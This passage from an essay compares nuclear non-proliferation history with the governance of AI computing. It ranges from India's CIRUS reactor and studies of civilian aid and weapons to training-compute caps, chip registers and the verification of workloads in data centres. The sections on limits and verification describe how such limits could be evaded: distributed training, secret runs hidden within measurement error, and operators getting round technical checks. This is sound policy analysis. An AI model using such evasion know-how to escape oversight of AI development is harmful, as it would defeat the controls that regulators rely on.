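India never joined, and its first nuclear test is the best-known case of peaceful assistance leading to a bomb. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply a research reactor, CIRUS, and the United States sold India the heavy water for it. The reactor started up in 1960. India had promised to use it only for peaceful purposes, but the IAEA had no right to inspect it. India built a reprocessing plant nearby, extracted plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel, and used it in the device it exploded in May 1974.

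The Indian government called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied that it had broken its promise. This position was not absurd at the time, since other governments had also studied using nuclear explosives for excavation and mining. But a nuclear explosive works the same way whether it is meant for mining or for war, so a promise of peaceful use did not limit what India could build.

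The case is weaker evidence against nuclear power than people often suppose, because CIRUS produced no electricity and India needed its own reprocessing plant to extract plutonium from the spent fuel. Receiving the reactor made a bomb easier for India to build, but not inevitable. Some scholars think India could have tested one within six to eighteen months of an order given as early as 1964, when China exploded its first bomb, but Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a test only in 1972.

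### Do civilian programmes lead to weapons?

Political scientists who have tested statistically whether India was typical have reached apparently opposite answers. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received peaceful assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. The pattern held even for apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, and Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

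In his thesis, from which the article grew, each additional agreement was associated with an increase of about 11% in the rate at which countries started weapons programmes and about 12% in the rate at which they acquired weapons. These are proportional increases in a very small yearly chance, so a 0.20% chance would become 0.22%. But the effect compounds in his model, and ten agreements would nearly triple the chance of a start. Other causes had much larger effects. Having a military rival raised the rate of starts by 868%, and crossing a threshold of industrial development raised it by 325%.

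An obvious objection is that a government that already wants a bomb will seek civilian help to get one. Fuhrmann tried to address this by estimating the two relationships together, and still found a link from assistance to weapons. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because the method depends on assumptions about what drives nuclear trade and what drives the pursuit of weapons.

Miller studied power programmes rather than agreements. He counted a country as having an energy programme if it was operating a power reactor or, in a broader version, building one. Twenty-eight countries met the broader definition without ever pursuing nuclear weapons. Of the seventeen that pursued weapons after 1954, ten had an energy programme at some point during the pursuit, but in only five did it come first. The yearly chance of starting a weapons programme between 1954 and 2000 was as follows:

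| Definition of an energy programme | Countries without one | Countries with one |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 0.25% | 0.17% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.20% | 0.51% |

Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised. Once Miller allowed for this, the difference in the second row, which appears to support Fuhrmann, shrank and was no longer statistically significant. He found no clear effect in any of the nine versions of the analysis he tried.

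These results come from very few events. Miller's percentages imply about fifteen weapons programme starts in nearly half a century. Four were in countries operating or building a power reactor, and only one of those countries already had a reactor running. Reclassifying a single country can therefore change the results. When Miller dropped Iran, which had suspended work on its reactor during the war with Iraq, most of the apparent support for the broader definition disappeared. Success rates also depend on how North Korea is classified. Among countries that sought the bomb, four of nine with energy programmes obtained it, against three of eight without. If North Korea counts as having had an energy programme, the rates become 50% and under 30%. With so few cases, the data cannot rule out a moderate effect in either direction, but they make a large one unlikely.

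Fuhrmann and Miller also measured different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began to build a reactor, so Miller's definition of an energy programme excludes them. The definition also excludes research reactors such as CIRUS, so India counts only because it was building power reactors when it began to pursue a bomb. Both findings could be true, since spreading nuclear knowledge widely may help some governments towards a weapon, while committing an economy to nuclear power may give a government reasons to avoid one.

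Miller's explanation for his result is political. He accepts that an energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also attracts foreign attention and gives suppliers something to withhold. When a country had an energy programme, American intelligence analysts underestimated the progress of its weapons programme in about 15% of assessments and overestimated it in 48%. When a country had none, the analysts underestimated progress in about 52% of assessments and overestimated it in 15%. Their assessments of countries with energy programmes were therefore only slightly more accurate overall. The sample is also limited to sixty assessments, all of which the government chose to declassify.

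Iraq's programme in the 1980s fits his account. The Central Intelligence Agency reported in 1983 that it could not identify a weapons programme, and judged that Iraq's chances of having a bomb by the 1990s depended critically on getting a reactor from abroad. Iraq instead worked on enrichment in secret, and was probably only a few years from a basic weapon when the Gulf War interrupted the work. A government determined to build a bomb may find a hidden enrichment plant more useful than a power station watched by foreigners.

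Suppliers' leverage is easiest to see in Taiwan, which had launched a weapons programme before it turned to nuclear power. By 1977 it expected reactors to provide half its electricity, and the United States controlled the fuel. When Washington demanded restrictions, most officials at a Taiwanese government meeting that year argued that the island had to accept them because of this dependence. Sweden had planned to get plutonium for weapons as a by-product of nuclear power, but it came to depend on American heavy water and then on American enriched fuel, both of which came with conditions. Taiwan and Sweden also relied on American goodwill for their security, as Miller acknowledges, so they were easy to pressure. India, Pakistan and South Africa used their energy programmes to justify plants that made material for bombs, and sanctions did not stop them.

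*The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation "Danger Zone"* suggests another way to reconcile the evidence. The risk of proliferation may be greatest in countries that have mastered only part of the fuel cycle. Countries with little nuclear technology cannot build a bomb, and those that have mastered the whole cycle without building one have already passed up many opportunities. This pattern is plausible, but the analysis is preliminary and covers few countries. It also does not show that mastering the fuel cycle makes a country less likely to build a bomb, since countries that mastered it peacefully, such as Japan, may already have had less reason to want one.

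### What "separable" can mean

Most countries can have nuclear power without the plants that make weapons material, but only because a few other countries enrich the fuel for them. Light-water reactors need enriched uranium, so the separation is between countries rather than within the technology. In Dasdan's table, the separability of nuclear technology rests on enrichment, but a country with its own enrichment plant can also use it to make weapons material.

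This kind of separation lasts only if suppliers offer fuel on terms that make a domestic fuel plant look unattractive, as the United States did in the 1960s by keeping enriched uranium cheap. Buyers also have to trust that the supply will continue. A policy brief from the Belfer Center (2017), based on Miller's article, warned that the decline of the American nuclear industry was weakening Washington's ability to enforce the rules through trade.

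The history also complicates the claim that economic entanglement makes restraint harder. Taiwan's need for nuclear electricity gave it a reason to accept limits. It could give up the route to a bomb without giving up its reactors, and if it refused, the United States could withhold the fuel they ran on.

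## How far AI computing can be divided into permitted and forbidden uses

A country can run nuclear power stations on purchased fuel without owning an enrichment plant. A similar arrangement for AI would let companies sell access to finished models but stop them from training more dangerous ones. The main obstacle is that data centres serving customers can usually also train models on the same chips, sometimes on the same day.

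### The work of one group of data centres

Amazon's Project Rainier supplies computing to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that the project was spread over three American states and needed roughly a gigawatt of power. Most of its chips served users. Anthropic used some of them for training in the evenings and paused those runs during the day, when customers needed the chips again.

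The chips can switch because all these jobs consist largely of the same arithmetic, the multiplication of large grids of numbers. In pre-training, usually the first stage of building a model, the model predicts the next fragment of a text. The chips then calculate how to adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. Together, the two steps take about six operations per weight for each fragment of text in a standard model. To answer a customer, the chips run only the prediction step, which takes about two.

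Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts many problems, such as programming tasks. A grader scores the attempts, and the chips adjust the weights to make successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, as is serving customers, and it often takes up much of the computing at this stage. From outside, chips doing reinforcement learning can therefore look much like chips serving customers.

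Research experiments use the same procedures on a smaller scale. An engineer might train a small model to test a new method before spending money on a large one. A government job, such as summarising intelligence reports, is ordinary inference and cannot be identified as military from its arithmetic, though it may run in a different building. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that states might hold many AI chips in sensitive military data centres and refuse to let anyone track them.

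### The comparison with enrichment

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024) likened training a model to enriching uranium. Chips correspond to mined uranium, less capable models to uranium enriched for fuel, and more capable models to uranium enriched for weapons. Both processes are slow and expensive, and inspectors could potentially monitor both. The paper described this as encouraging, because states had managed the risks of enrichment, more or less, for decades. It added that chips might be easier to control in one respect, because a single company carries out some steps in their production, whereas between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear exporters' control list.

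Sastry and colleagues also described where the comparison between chips and enriched uranium fails. Chips are machines rather than material, so a chip is more like a centrifuge, and a data centre more like an enrichment plant. A capable model has a much wider range of uses than enriched uranium. A state that knows how to design a bomb must still make the material for it, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can skip the training.

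More important for separability, power stations and enrichment plants are separate facilities, whereas the same machines can both train AI models and run them. The comparison also predates commercial "reasoning" models, which give better answers by computing for longer, so a model's capability now depends less on its training alone than it did in early 2024.

### A limit on training computation

Many proposals would limit the number of operations a developer may use to train a model. Training a standard model with one trillion weights on 15 trillion fragments of text takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which would fall just under a limit of 10²⁶. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, describes a regime in which states would ban training above a threshold, move large clusters of chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that could undermine the threshold.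 Companies could still run existing models.

A cap on the size of training runs would block the largest new models, whatever their purpose. Since one training run can make a model both more useful for medical assistance and more dangerous as a hacking tool, customers would keep their existing services but lose the improvements larger models would have brought.

The threshold also becomes less effective as developers learn to get the same results from less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures this by placing models on a common capability scale and looking for later models that match an earlier one with less training computation. The paper had too little data to establish whether the efficiency gains depend on model size, which a regulator of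 the largest training runs would need to know.

Estimates for inference are lower than the top of that range. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an estimate from Gundlach and colleagues that better algorithms cut the cost of running openly available models at a fixed score on a science test by a factor of 3.22 a year (90% confidence interval 1.54 to 6.75). The estimate rests on only two benchmarks and a small group of models over a short period, but it is close to the paper's estimate for pre-training.

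Suppose a law forbids training runs above 10²⁶ operations and a dangerous capability now requires 10²⁷, ten times the limit. If the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, it reaches the limit after log 10 ÷ log *g* years, which is 2.1 years when *g* is 3. The table also covers a capability that now requires 100 times the limit.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Basis | Needs 10 times the limit today | Needs 100 times the limit today |
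|---|---|---|---|
| 1.54 times | Low end for inference | 5.3 years | 10.7 years |
| 3 times | Low end for training | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6.75 times | High end for inference | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 60 times | High end for training | 7 months | 13 months |

The calculation assumes a steady gain and a fixed limit. Regulators could instead lower the limit over time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests doing so whenever a model matches earlier performance with less computation. To keep pace with a threefold yearly gain, a limit of 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ within four years. Each reduction would bring more companies and universities under the rule.

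A shortage of computing might slow the efficiency gains. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that researchers need chips to develop and test better algorithms. But a limit on individual training runs does not restrict small experiments, which together use a great deal of computing. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), reports that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research as well for restraint to last more than a few months.

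Developers could also stay under the limit by relying more on inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that would normally require 10²⁶ training operations but might need only 10²⁴ if the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts at each problem. If efficiency triples each year, this hundredfold reduction equals more than four years of progress. These figures are illustrative rather than measured. The developer would also need extra computing every time the model was used. Barnett notes that dangerous amounts of inference might therefore be possible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring. But none of the threshold rules that *Beyond Training* reviewed imposes any duty on inference.

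OpenAI's models show that capability now only loosely follows the size of the final training run. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less computation in its final run than the earlier GPT-4.5, although its development, including experiments, probably used more. A rule based only on final runs would have treated GPT-5, the newer flagship, as the smaller concern. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger runs, so training computation may still be a useful warning sign even if it is a poor measure of danger.

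### Limits on cluster size and a register of chips

A limit on cluster size would restrict training more than serving customers. Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Chips must share their results during training, whereas copies of a finished model can serve different customers independently. Sastry and colleagues therefore considered physical limits on the connections between chips, which would obstruct large training runs but leave most service to customers intact. The civilian users most affected would be companies that train large models for harmless purposes, which would have to use monitored data centres or give up the work.

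Where to set the limit depends on how long a cluster can run. Nvidia's widely used H100 chip has a rated speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second at low precision, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). If training achieves 40% of that speed, 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks, while 1,000 would need four years. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁰ operations a second as a common cluster limit in regulatory proposals. That equals the rated speed of about 50,000 H100s, which could perform the same training in a month, so a limit meant to prevent unmonitored training on that scale would have to be much lower. Even a limit of 1,000 chips would weaken as training became more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, then after two years those chips could reach the same capability in little more than five months.

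Distributed training, which spreads one run over many separate clusters, is a more direct way around the limit. It works best when the clusters rarely need to exchange data. Reinforcement learning suits it fairly well because separate groups of chips can generate attempts on their own and send back only the results. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size limit further, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers. He admits that a competent adversary might evade the internet providers' checks, and that a lower size limit would make inspections more intrusive.

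A register of chips would not block anything by itself, but it would make a secret cluster harder to assemble. It would also put little burden on civilian users, who could keep using their chips if they reported the chips' locations. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold, because so few factories make them. He also proposes building location reporting into future chips and encouraging small customers to rent computing remotely instead of buying hardware. A register limited to the leading AI companies would miss too much computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.

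Inspectors can count chips, as they count reactor fuel rods. Finding a sealed fuel rod in place confirms that nobody has extracted its plutonium, but finding a chip in its registered location doesn't show whether it is doing forbidden work. The register is also missing smuggled chips and military stockpiles, and efficiency gains make each missing chip more useful.

### Recognising forbidden work inside a data centre

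If training and inference share a building, inspectors need to know what the chips are doing. Classifying workloads could preserve more civilian use than a shutdown, because operators could keep serving customers while forbidden training is blocked. One approach relies on outward signs such as power use or network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes an earlier proposal for network equipment that would limit traffic according to the type of work. These signs become less reliable as training relies more on reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference.

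A more robust approach, described in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), is to check what operators declare. The operator declares each job, and a separate trusted cluster repeats part of it to check that the code and data produce the claimed result. Sensors such as power meters provide an estimate of the data centre's total computing. If the declared jobs add up to less, the operator may be hiding some of its work. Reinforcement learning is easier to identify this way because inspectors can test the code itself.

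Small errors cause trouble here, as they do in accounting for nuclear material. A fleet equivalent to one million H100s, running at 40% of its rated speed, would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁸ operations a year. An error of 1% would be 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for two secret training runs at a limit of 10²⁶ operations each. Hiding the runs would still be difficult, because the operator would have to coordinate small amounts of spare capacity across the fleet or free a large group of chips without inspectors noticing.

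Baker and colleagues identify six ways to verify compliance, of which three are technical (security features in the chips, devices that intercept network traffic and external sensors) and three rely on people (whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work). Baker and colleagues think each could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own, but they expect that operators could circumvent the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The methods that rely on people are closer to being ready, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

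A later paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*, proposes recording the traffic between an entire cluster and the outside world, so that inspectors would not have to trust every chip. It leaves open which jobs a treaty should allow and how to establish that a declared job is harmless. Barnett writes that rivals who do not trust any monitoring may demand to see every workload or insist that the other side switch off its chips. Switching them off would also end the civilian benefits of inference.

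### A ban on automated AI research

Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about intelligence recursion, which a limit on model size addresses only indirectly. A ban on automated research would target it directly and leave most businesses free to use AI. Among civilian users, the ban would mainly burden AI companies, which would have to return some research to human staff. However, the boundary is hard to draw, because a model that repairs an accounting program can use the same skills to improve a training program, and both jobs run as inference.

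Barnett describes two ways to enforce limits on dangerous inference. Monitors could look for prohibited work, including AI research, or confirm that chips run only approved models. Either method would have to cover even small clusters, since a model that took 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. Even if the owner of a dangerous model deleted it, they could not prove to rivals that no copies remained.

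Because of these difficulties, Barnett recommends stopping before anyone trains a model that can automate AI research. Inspectors could then concentrate on large training runs and on the fairly small number of people who can advance the field. He assumes that existing models are safe enough to keep running. That assumption becomes harder to defend as companies use their models for more of their own research, because he counts a model as dangerous if it substantially helps to develop dangerous successors.

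A ban could also limit the experiments that an automated researcher runs. An AI system may suggest thousands of new algorithms, but many of them require substantial computing to test. Limiting experiments would therefore slow the research without requiring monitors to judge every request for help with code. However, efficiency gains would weaken the limit, and some useful ideas need little testing.

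### Separate budgets on shared machines

Large training runs still need many chips and a great deal of power. The companies that conduct them track research separately from serving customers, and their accounts show that both are substantial, although sources draw the line between the two differently.

| Company and period | Research and training | Serving customers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research | $1.8 billion | Epoch AI |
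| OpenAI, 2025 | About half of computing | About half | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion, including internal use | $2.4 billion, plus up to $0.6 billion for free access | Tom's Hardware |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from press reports. The newest figures come from Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing, as analysed in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. In the first half of 2026, at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on computing went to serving paying customers, and at least 66% went to training, research and internal use. According to the filing, customer demand exceeded the available computing. A ban on large training runs could therefore free chips to serve more customers, at least until existing models fell too far behind what customers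 wanted.

Activities with separate budgets can still run on the same machines. Anthropic's filing describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and the company does not disclose how it divides that resource. The accounts record how Anthropic used its chips but do not restrict how it uses them later. They also combine training with the company's internal use of Claude, so an outsider cannot tell from them how much research Anthropic has automated.

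Some hardware is better suited to either training models or serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 chips, was inefficient for training because it mixed different types of chip. Its owner leased it to Anthropic, which planned to use it mainly to serve customers. But inefficiency would do little to stop a government willing to pay the extra cost, and newer facilities combine both kinds of work. According to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026), the company was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II while also renting capacity there to Anthropic.

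Ownership may separate permitted from forbidden uses more firmly than hardware does. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon host finished models and sell access to them, and Epoch AI notes that the developer may then be unable to move those chips to research. This is the closest existing equivalent to running a reactor on purchased fuel. But the cloud company could still train models on the chips itself, so the limit would have to apply to it too.

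## How much nuclear power and AI weigh in national economies

The argument's second premise, that civilian nuclear power was economically modest and AI is central, can be true by one measure and false by another. A technology's economic weight can be measured by its share of a country's investment or output, by how much other industries depend on it, or by how much of investors' wealth is tied to it. A power station that accounts for 1% of national output can still stop most of a country's factories if it fails, and companies can spend heavily on a technology for years before it produces much.

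### Nuclear power in its strongest years

Nuclear power's share of world electricity peaked at 17.5% in 1996 and was 9.0% in 2025, according to RenewEconomy, which cites the annual World Nuclear Industry Status Report. The share fell because other sources grew faster. Reactors generated more electricity in 2025 than ever, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025*.

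Electricity is a small part of what an economy produces. In the mid-1980s, towards the end of the main period of US reactor building, Americans spent about $150 billion a year on electricity. That was about 3.5% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Reactors generated roughly a sixth of the electricity, so nuclear power was worth a little over 0.5% of GDP. This is an overestimate, because customers' bills also paid for power lines.

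American statistics on investment in power plants, such as FRED's *Private fixed investment in structures*, combine reactors with other plants, so any figure for nuclear investment alone is an estimate. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) reports that in the 12 years after the first private order, utilities ordered another 222 gigawatts of nuclear capacity. Building all of it over 20 years at $3,000 per kilowatt in mid-1980s prices would have cost about $33 billion a year, or 0.8% of American GDP in 1985. Utilities cancelled many of the orders, so average spending was probably lower, though the busiest years may have come close to that figure.

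Most countries could also replace nuclear power with other energy sources. Coal was a dirtier but workable substitute, and American coal burning rose by 64% between 1975 and 1985, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *We Begin Bombing in Five Minutes*. Italy, Kazakhstan, Lithuania, Germany and Taiwan have given up nuclear power altogether, according to The Ecologist's *Nuclear industry 'is fizzling out'*. Lithuania got most of its electricity from a single plant until 2009, when it closed the plant as a condition of joining the European Union and then had to import much of its power. Taiwan closed its last reactor in 2025, although it had once planned to rely heavily on nuclear power.

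### France and other heavy users

France is the main exception to the claim that nuclear power played a modest role in national economies. The shares of national electricity in this table come from *The Nuclear Renaissance*, an unsigned compilation by Oort Cloud Report.

| Country | Electricity from nuclear power | Position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| France | 67.3% | Nuclear-weapon state |
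| Slovakia | 60.6% | No nuclear weapons, full safeguards |
| Ukraine | About 50% | No nuclear weapons, full safeguards |
| South Korea | 31.7% | No nuclear weapons, full safeguards |
| United States | 18.2% | Nuclear-weapon state |
| China | 4.7% | Nuclear-weapon state |

Even in France, nuclear power accounts for only a small share of GDP. If French customers spent the same 3.5% of GDP on electricity as Americans did in the 1980s, nuclear electricity would be worth about 2.4% of French GDP. But that share understates what France would lose without nuclear power. Trains, hospitals and factories all need electricity, and nothing could quickly replace two-thirds of the supply, so nuclear power is central to the French economy.

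Heavy dependence on nuclear power did not stop Slovakia and Ukraine from accepting limits, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty let them keep their reactors running. Both get half or more of their electricity from reactors, and both have renounced nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA inspection. They inherited Soviet-designed reactors and had political reasons for joining the treaty, so we can't tell how much economics influenced them. France is a poor test of whether such dependence makes a state refuse limits, because it tested a bomb in 1960 and joined the treaty only in 1992, as one of the five states allowed to keep nuclear weapons.

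### Spending on AI data centres

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in October 2026 four American companies expected to invest a total of $720–740 billion that year, up from about $640 billion in their January forecasts. Amazon expected to invest $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. In the third quarter, the four spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

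These totals include spending abroad and on things that have little to do with AI, so they differ from American investment in AI. Amazon spends the most, but servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025, according to *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by US Federal Reserve economists (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026).

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, instead uses figures for investment within the United States. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), he puts spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Because companies were buying computers before the AI boom, he also calculates how far spending has risen above its 2015–2022 trend, which was 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI similarly counts only above-trend spending on computers.

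Nuclear construction was never close to 2.5% of American GDP. To reach that share, utilities would have had to spend about $108 billion on reactors in 1985, when all their assets were worth little more than $400 billion.

The gap may widen. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projects $10.3 trillion of American investment in AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year. That would be larger, relative to the economy, than the country's booms in canals, railways, electrification, highways and telecommunications. It would include 183 gigawatts of data centres completed by 2032, nearly as much as the reactor capacity that utilities ordered in their 12 busiest years. He estimates that an AI data centre costs $41 billion per gigawatt of power it uses, which is high mainly because of the chips. But the projection assumes that companies can keep raising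 the money. He expects the capital spending of the five largest firms, including Oracle, to exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026.

### How imports change AI's share of growth

Investment of 2.5% of GDP raises GDP by less than 2.5%, because the United States imports most of the equipment. GDP is the sum of consumer spending, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports, which are subtracted because the country bought them but did not make them. If an American company buys $100 million of servers from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100 million, and American GDP does not change.

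The best-known example comes from Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe. According to *AI Is Distorting Practically Everything About the Economy*, a May 2026 column in Hindustan Times by Greg Ip of the Wall Street Journal, Tedeschi calculated that computer spending contributed 1.7 percentage points of the first quarter's 2% growth, but only 0.4 points after subtracting imports. Its share of growth was therefore 85% before subtracting imports and 20% after.

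Tedeschi's first figure is unusually high. The Washington think tank CEPR attributed 0.58 points of that quarter's growth to investment in computers and 0.51 to software, so he presumably counted a wider range of purchases.

Soto and his Federal Reserve colleagues add up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtract part of the net imports of computers and parts, since households buy some of the imported computers. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) puts the result for the first quarter of 2026 at 0.73 of 2.1 percentage points of GDP growth, after subtracting 0.45 points for imports. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* puts it at 0.63 of 1.6, probably because the two articles used different versions of the GDP data. Both figures are higher than Tedeschi's 0.4, partly because they include software, much of which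 Americans write themselves.

Knightley made a similar calculation for the Dutch bank ING in August 2026, in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, but covered a whole year rather than a single quarter.

| Estimate | Period | Share of US growth before subtracting imports | After subtracting imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tedeschi | First quarter of 2026 | 85% | 20% |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | 56% | 35% |
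| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | 44% | 36% |

Quarterly figures can be misleading because companies import equipment in bursts. AI investment added 0.75 percentage points to growth in the last quarter of 2025 before subtracting imports, but only 0.14 after, by the Federal Reserve economists' method. Figures for longer periods are steadier, but forecasters still disagree about them. The bank Wells Fargo estimated that AI accounted for about a quarter of growth over the past year after subtracting imports, according to Marketplace's *Second quarter GDP growth is brought to you by the letters A* (2026). The consultancy Capital Economics estimated that AI investment added about 0.3 points to growth in 2025 and expected roughly the same for 2026, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular*. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, told the Atlantic Council that the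 contribution in 2025 was "basically zero", according to Gizmodo.

Gizmodo also cites a much larger figure from Furman, who calculated that 92% of American growth between January and June 2025 came from investment in software and computing equipment. That figure did not adjust for imports, and the rest of the economy was hardly growing at the time. In such conditions, even a small sector can account for most of the growth. A sector that makes up 2.5% of GDP and grows by 30% in a year adds 0.75 percentage points to GDP growth. That is three-quarters of the total if the economy grows by 1%, but only a quarter if it grows by 3%.

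A share of growth also doesn't show how the economy would have performed without the AI boom, since some of the money, workers and electricity would have been used elsewhere. Furman later estimated this with a simulation in the Federal Reserve's main economic model. Above-trend spending is 1.3% of GDP, and he assumes that 75% of it goes on imports, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP as extra demand for American goods and services. In the simulation, GDP in the third quarter of 2026 is about 0.3% higher than it would have been without the buildout, which adds less than 0.15 percentage points a year to growth over the two years or so since the surge began. The extra demand also pushes up interest rates in the model, which holds back other investment. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres did fall, from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, though the simulation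 can't establish how much of the fall AI caused. Furman cautions that this is only one model and that it leaves out any gain from using AI.

The CBS report gives a far larger figure, stating that Federal Reserve researchers estimated AI-related spending at roughly 20% of GDP over the preceding year. Its description closely matches the note by Soto and colleagues, but that note measures AI's contribution to GDP growth and does not contain the 20% figure. A fifth of American GDP would be about $6.7 trillion, eight times what Furman counts for all data centres and their equipment. CBS probably mistook a share of GDP growth for a share of GDP.

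### Output from using AI

Building data centres raises GDP while the work lasts. If AI becomes central to the economy, as its developers expect, it will be because people produce more with it.

In August 2025, 55% of Americans and 37% of American workers used generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, according to *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that adoption among firms is growing quickly, but that most firms still use AI very little or not at all.

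Knightley cites bank records suggesting that only 2–3% of American households spend money on AI tools, typically $20–30 a month. With about 130 million households, that is between $0.6 billion and $1.4 billion a year. GDP therefore excludes much of the value that people get from free AI services, as it does with other free online services. Businesses also pay for AI, and Carollo and colleagues report that the firms that develop AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output.

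The largest revenues from the AI boom so far have gone to its suppliers. *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*, a September 2026 Bloomberg article published by NDTV, reports that Nvidia's revenue was about $27 billion four years earlier and that analysts expected $410 billion for its current financial year. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told CBS that to justify continued investment at the present level, the major AI companies would need about $2 trillion in revenue by the early 2030s, which he considered very unlikely.

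AI's effect on productivity, or output per hour of work, is also small so far. Experiments regularly find that people finish particular tasks faster with AI. Looking across whole industries, Soto and colleagues found that productivity has grown faster in those most exposed to AI, such as finance and information, but that it was already doing so before the AI boom. Carollo and colleagues likewise attribute most of the recent rise in American productivity to causes that predate generative AI.

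Speeding up one task may do little for a firm if the next step is as slow as before. Firms also need time to reorganise, and productivity gains from earlier general-purpose technologies often appeared years after the investment. Official statistics may also miss some of the benefit, especially in services, where statisticians often infer output from revenue. If AI makes a service cheaper, the measured output of that service may fall even though customers receive just as much. The weak figures are therefore poor evidence that AI will have little effect, but they show that the economy does not yet depend on AI for much of its output.

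For most ordinary work in 2026, the substitute for AI is the way people worked before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and most firms still largely work that way. Dasdan's table lists AI as having no substitute, which is too strong for this kind of work but may be right for military competition. Replacing AI will become harder as firms retrain staff and rebuild their procedures around it, just as few companies kept a steam engine in reserve once they had wired their factories for electric motors.

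### Share prices and household wealth

AI is much more prominent in the stock market than in economic output. In May 2026, Ip wrote that the seven large technology companies known as the "Magnificent Seven" made up more than a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of leading American companies. According to Furman, seven companies closely tied to the AI buildout account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of all American public companies since the release of ChatGPT. These firms also make money from phones, advertising and online shopping, so their total value overstates the part that depends on AI. Even so, nuclear power was never as prominent in the stock market.

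Rising share prices affect the rest of the economy because shareholders spend some of their gains. Knightley assumes that American households spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth. Their financial assets have grown by $33 trillion since late 2022, which implies about $500 billion of extra spending over that period, or $144 billion a year (0.44% of GDP). He overstates AI's effect by crediting it with the whole increase in wealth, but others arrive at similar figures. Brown puts the effect at about 0.5% of GDP growth in 2026. In Furman's simulation, including the gains in AI shares roughly doubles the boost from the buildout, to 0.6% of GDP.

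The stock market therefore seems to have raised American GDP about as much as building data centres has. This part of AI's economic weight depends on what investors expect the companies to earn, and it could shrink quickly even if every model kept running.

### Taiwan, South Korea and China

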